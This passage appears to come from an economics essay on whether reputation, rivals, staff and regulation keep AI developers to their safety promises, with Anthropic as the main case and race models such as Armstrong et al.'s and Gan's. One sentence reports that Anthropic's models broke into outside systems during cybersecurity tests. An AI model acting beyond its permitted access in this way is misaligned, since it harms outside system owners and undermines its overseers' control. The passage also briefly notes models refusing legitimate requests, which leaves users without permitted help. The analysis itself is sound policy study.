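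Azhar's figure on new models suggests that Anthropic's customers also change models quickly, though they may only be moving from one version of Claude to the next. They have good reason to switch when a new model writes better software, and they can judge that within days. They cannot judge the model's safety testing in the same way, so developers, like the experts in Mimra and colleagues' experiment, are tempted to cheat where customers won't notice.

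### When customers have objected to a developer's conduct

The clearest case of a customer leaving over a developer's conduct involves Anthropic and the American government. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company refused to loosen its restrictions to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

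Here a customer left because the developer kept to its rules, so the lost business is part of L, like that of car owners who leave a strict garage. Despite this loss, Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. But the government, unlike an ordinary customer, could also declare a supplier a security risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that other customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

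Press reports in early 2026 also described users moving from ChatGPT to Claude after ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. These users would be carrying out the exit threat by leaving a company they saw as too permissive. But the dispute was about how the military could use AI, not whether a developer had run the tests described in its safety framework. Consumers can also install a second chatbot without giving up the first, so a rise in Claude downloads would not show that OpenAI had lost their business for good.

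Customers can also complain without leaving. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with a safeguard that quietly downgraded certain requests. Fortune reported that the company changed course within days after criticism. Such complaints could help or hurt safety, because users may want the company to be more honest about the safeguard or to loosen it.

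Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its growth slowed sharply that quarter, with $5.4 billion of added revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Customers might have been reacting to the break-ins, but Mowshowitz offers other explanations. He thinks that Claude had fallen behind in practical quality, that customers disliked several of its recent models, and that OpenAI's Astra model impressed people. He also mentions problems with Fable's data retention rules and a possible seasonal dip.

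Total revenue still rose by 47 percent, so customers did not leave en masse during the quarter. We don't know how fast revenue would have grown without the incidents. Customers may also have judged a loss of control during a test less harshly than they would a deliberate breach of a published promise.

The data rules could be another case in which a safeguard loses a developer business. Records of users' requests can help a developer detect misuse, but many companies don't want a supplier to keep their confidential data. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September Anthropic began offering businesses a system that keeps none of their data but still monitors automatically for misuse. A developer that can satisfy such customers while still monitoring reduces L, and no longer has to choose between their business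 and its promise.

Anthropic's warnings to investors cover both kinds of reputational risk. It said that its models could take harmful actions on their own, and that insurers might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. It also warned that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely or damaging the risks are.

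In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes argues that failures by AI agents could damage businesses' trust and lead to lawsuits and tighter regulation. Rolfes also notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. If customers chose Anthropic for its safety, a broken safety promise should hurt it more than it would hurt a developer from whom they expected less, as in Cabral's model of firms that have to live up to expectations.

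### Which terms are known

The table sets out what these figures reveal about each term in the condition for Anthropic.

| Term | What is known | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| G, the gain from cheating | Skipping a test saves a similar amount at any size, while releasing a model that should be held back gains more for a large firm | The amount at stake in each particular promise |
| d, the chance of discovery | Customers cannot see most safety testing | How often employees, outside testers or officials would expose a breach |
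| δ, the weight on future profit | Anthropic has ample cash and plans two decades ahead | Its chance of keeping up with its rivals |
| V_G, profit with a good reputation | Investors expect it to be very large | Whether the profits will arrive |
| V_B, profit with a bad reputation | Many customers can leave at short notice | How many would leave over a broken safety promise, and for how long |
| L, profit lost by being honest | The federal government left over restrictions on use | How many other customers would prefer a more lenient supplier |

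Selling shares to the public may raise d a little, because a company has to tell investors about important risks. In its amended filing, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it might "imminently" reach a threshold for AI-driven progress set by its own safety framework. Investors can hold a company to such statements in court, but customers usually cannot hold it to a safety framework that way.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on V_B. Suppose a breach has a 10 percent chance of coming to light, δ is 0.9, and customers who leave come back after a year. Suppose also that Anthropic's revenue stays at the third-quarter rate and its margin on serving customers stays at 85 percent. If skipping a set of tests would save it $100 million, the risk of losing customers who bring in about 2 percent of its revenue would be enough to deter it. For the same saving, a developer a tenth of the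 size would be deterred only by the risk of losing 19 percent of its revenue.

A promise to hold back a finished model is much harder to keep. If releasing the model would raise revenue by 10 percent for three months, Anthropic would gain about $1.4 billion by breaking the promise. Keeping it would then be more profitable only if breaking it drove away customers who bring in at least 28 percent of revenue, and that percentage would be the same for a developer of any size. A larger number of acceptable rivals would make it easier for that many customers to leave, but it would also make the delay more expensive, because customers waiting for the new model could buy a competitor's instead.

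## AI developers' safety promises under pressure from rivals

A close rival can make a safety promise more expensive for an AI developer to keep. Suppose a developer has promised to delay a model until it fixes a safety problem, which takes three months. If nobody else has a comparable model, the delay costs the developer $1 billion in sales. If a rival is about to release one, the delay might also cut the developer's chance of leading the market next year from 50 to 30 percent. If the lead is worth $10 billion, that costs another $2 billion, so the gain from cheating, G, rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. A developer that expects to lose $2 billion of future business by breaking its promise would keep it if there were no rival but break it if there were one, even though its reputation is worth the same in both cases.

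### A race that careful teams lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure from rivals as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e, or "enmity", measures how much the teams mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

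Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

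s = μ/(e × n),

or the teams take full precautions if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4. A team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway, so it has less to lose by taking a risk.

The table gives the chance of disaster for the same values of μ and e.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
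|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second-strongest. That lead is smaller on average when there are more teams.

Adding teams can also make the race safer, but only when skill matters much more than cutting corners. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, then rises to 3.8 percent with ten.

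### Adding discovery, shared winnings and a common rule

The teams in this race have no customers, so the only penalty for carelessness is the disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a longer race in which teams choose in every round whether to pay for precautions or skip them and move faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a reputational penalty. The teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product.

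For example, suppose the market is worth $4 million a round, precautions cost each team $1 million, and skipping them makes a team one and a half times as fast. Two careful teams earn $1 million each. If one of them skips precautions, it takes 60 percent of the market, or $2.4 million, but loses that if it is discovered. The chance of discovery must be at least 58 percent to deter it. With three teams in the same market, the figure would be 81 percent, because each would earn less from being careful. A prize for finishing first would raise both figures.

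A team also has less reason to cut corners if losing hurts less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues to a winner that shares its profits. If sharing reduced the harm of losing (e in the model) from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster with five teams that know nothing about their capabilities would fall from 60 to 20 percent.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Only one developer can lead at a time, so a market with more developers has more of them behind. But unlike AI developers, the participants had no brand to protect and no staff who might object.

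Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how the number of developers might affect their speed. Going slower gives a developer more time to learn how to make its models safe. In the model, a developer accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard, a running sum of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

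Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the risk. The second grows with N because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from. A rule that sets the same pace for every developer removes both effects and leaves only r.

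| Developers | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| Any number, with a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the other values to fit it, so the table's figures are not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. For the table, Gan also assumes that an extra developer adds risk only by making the others go faster. If each developer brings its own risk, developers may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers.

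If one of three developers slows down alone to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Gan leaves out the profit from serving customers, so no developer in the model gains business by being careful. The results therefore show how rivals change G, but not how far reputation could offset that change.

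### Promises that depend on what rivals do

AI developers have addressed pressure from rivals in their safety frameworks. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In a later document about its legal duties in California and Europe, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

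Google DeepMind says in its Frontier Safety Framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if other developers adopt similar ones. This gives the company a reason to want rivals to follow, but unlike OpenAI's clause, the statement does not specify when the company might do less.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with a third version, which drops the promise to pause regardless of what others do. One executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. According to the same report, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could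 slow down without help from regulators.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen", but it gave up the promise because the situation looked likely enough to prepare for.

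Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. It makes no promise to wait when a close rival is careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

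Waiting puts a developer at the least disadvantage in these situations. A clear leader can delay without being overtaken, and a developer whose rivals are all careful is less likely to face one that rushes ahead. The narrower promise may be easier to believe, although it could be seen as a retreat from the only part that was hard to keep. By the reasoning of Klein and Leffler's buyers, a promise that everyone expects a company to break gives little assurance.

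More rivals make such clauses less protective. Suppose each rival has an 80 percent chance of adopting strong safeguards, independently of the others. With one rival, there is an 80 percent chance that Anthropic has to match its safeguards. With four, the chance that all of them adopt strong safeguards falls to 41 percent. There is then a 59 percent chance that at least one does not, and one such rival is enough for OpenAI's clause to apply.

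The new commitments may soon matter. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if AI could replace its whole research staff, or if the company sees AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the company activated part of the policy in November 2026. Its obligation to delay therefore now depends largely on how it judges its rivals.

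A company that openly changes a published promise may lose some of the trust it would lose by secretly breaking it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. If so, the damage extends to rivals, as it did to the other German car makers after the Volkswagen scandal.

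### Whom the promises protect

Customers have more reason to punish a developer for breaking a promise if the promise was meant to protect them. The table sorts some common promises by who benefits.

| Promise | Whom it mainly protects | What a customer is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers and service | The customer | Errors and outages |
| Keeping the customer's data private | The customer | A leak, if it comes to light |
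| Keeping AI agents from doing damage | The customer and outsiders | Some of the accidents |
| Refusing to help make weapons | Outsiders | Harmless requests that the model refuses |
| Delaying a dangerous model | Outsiders | The wait |

When a developer keeps the promises in the last two rows, customers mainly notice the inconvenience. If a model refuses to answer a biologist's legitimate question, the biologist has a reason to try a more permissive one, like the owner of an old car looking for a lenient emissions test. Anthropic's policy allows it to exempt trusted users from some of these restrictions, which should reduce the business it loses this way.

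There is little direct evidence that buyers pay extra to protect outsiders. Some users reportedly left ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which suggests that some care about outsiders, though not necessarily about safety testing. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast after it dropped its promise to pause, so any loss of business over the change was small compared with the growth in demand. But customers who cared about safety may have been more impressed by its refusal to loosen its restrictions for the American government than disappointed by the new policy.

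Staff are probably a more attentive audience than customers. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Employees can also see things that customers cannot. Anthropic has committed to show its full risk reports to at least 200 of its employees, let staff report breaches anonymously, and not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. These measures raise d, the chance of discovery.

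A researcher who disapproves of one developer's conduct can take a job with another, so the threat of losing staff is stronger when there are more rivals, even if customers are indifferent. However, many employees own shares in their company, so a promise that slows its growth costs them money too.

Investors are less likely to discipline a developer. They would lose heavily if a disaster destroyed the company, but they would bear little of the harm to anyone else. Anthropic's high valuation in June, four months after it gave up its unilateral promise, gives no sign that the change deterred them.

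### Do rivals copy good practice?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out that customers, courts and regulators all give companies reasons to make safe products. They also warned that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, and looked for ways to help rivals cooperate.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can spread good practice, a process he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. This mechanism requires rivals, because a company that faces no competition for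 staff has no such reason to copy another's practices.

The spread of safety frameworks gives this argument some support. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks provided a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But governments were also pressing for frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, so we cannot tell how much competition for staff or customers contributed to their spread.

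Something similar happened in 2026 with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with much the same access as employees. Anthropic unilaterally committed to them, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then recommended similar steps. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord in September. It calls for independent audits but, as Gan points out, sets no penalties or limits on speed and does not require companies to publish the results. Customers may therefore learn little from the accord.

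A developer gives up much less by publishing a safety framework and letting auditors in than by holding back a model, and only the less demanding practices have spread widely. Companies can also copy a rival's retreat from its promises. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should promise to pause if Anthropic could not.

A race to the top on safety can also speed up AI development. Amodei accepts that being ahead gives a company more influence on its rivals but "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also suspects that recruits sometimes praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

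In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others against doing so, and the organisers also cited the February change. Anthropic responds that the industry would be less safe if careful companies fell behind. Whether that is true depends on what its rivals would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The history of the frameworks suggests that competition can improve testing and disclosure, but gives much less reason to expect a company to wait when a rival will not.

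### Whether rules would favour the largest developers

Within nine hours in September 2026, the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, replied that they could slow down without asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than official approval, to discipline them (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

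Anthropic has since taken such a step. At the end of November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This shows that a developer will sometimes wait without a law or a binding agreement. But a company that pauses general release can still train better models and use them itself, so it may lose less of its technical lead than if it paused development.

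Amodei wants legislation that would bind every frontier developer. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would turn the rules to their advantage.

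David Sacks's objection has an economic basis. A $50 million audit would take less than a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) describes his criticism of a proposal to apply safety rules to models above a certain amount of computing. The threshold was about a hundredth of the computing that leading models use, so it could burden smaller developers and reduce the number of rivals.

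This is an argument against a low threshold more than against a common rule. A higher threshold would spare smaller developers unnecessary costs, as Anthropic's policy recommends. A speed limit would also restrain the leading companies, although it could protect their position if it made them harder to catch.

Liability alone would not give developers the same incentive. A company can pay no more than it owns, so the threat of damages only weakly deters it from risking a catastrophe that would cost far more than that. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want liability to remain in force alongside regulation.

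If the developers instead agreed on a pace of research, they might break competition law. American courts rejected the engineers' claim that a ban on price competition protected the public. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges agreements on standards case by case and suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Even a lawful agreement would need monitoring, because a developer could still gain a lead by secretly going faster.

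Merging AI developers would reduce the pressure to race, but it would also leave dissatisfied customers and staff with fewer developers to switch to. An enforced limit on the speed of development would reduce the pressure without removing those alternatives, as long as enough developers could afford to comply. The limit would be less effective if it didn't cover foreign developers. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.
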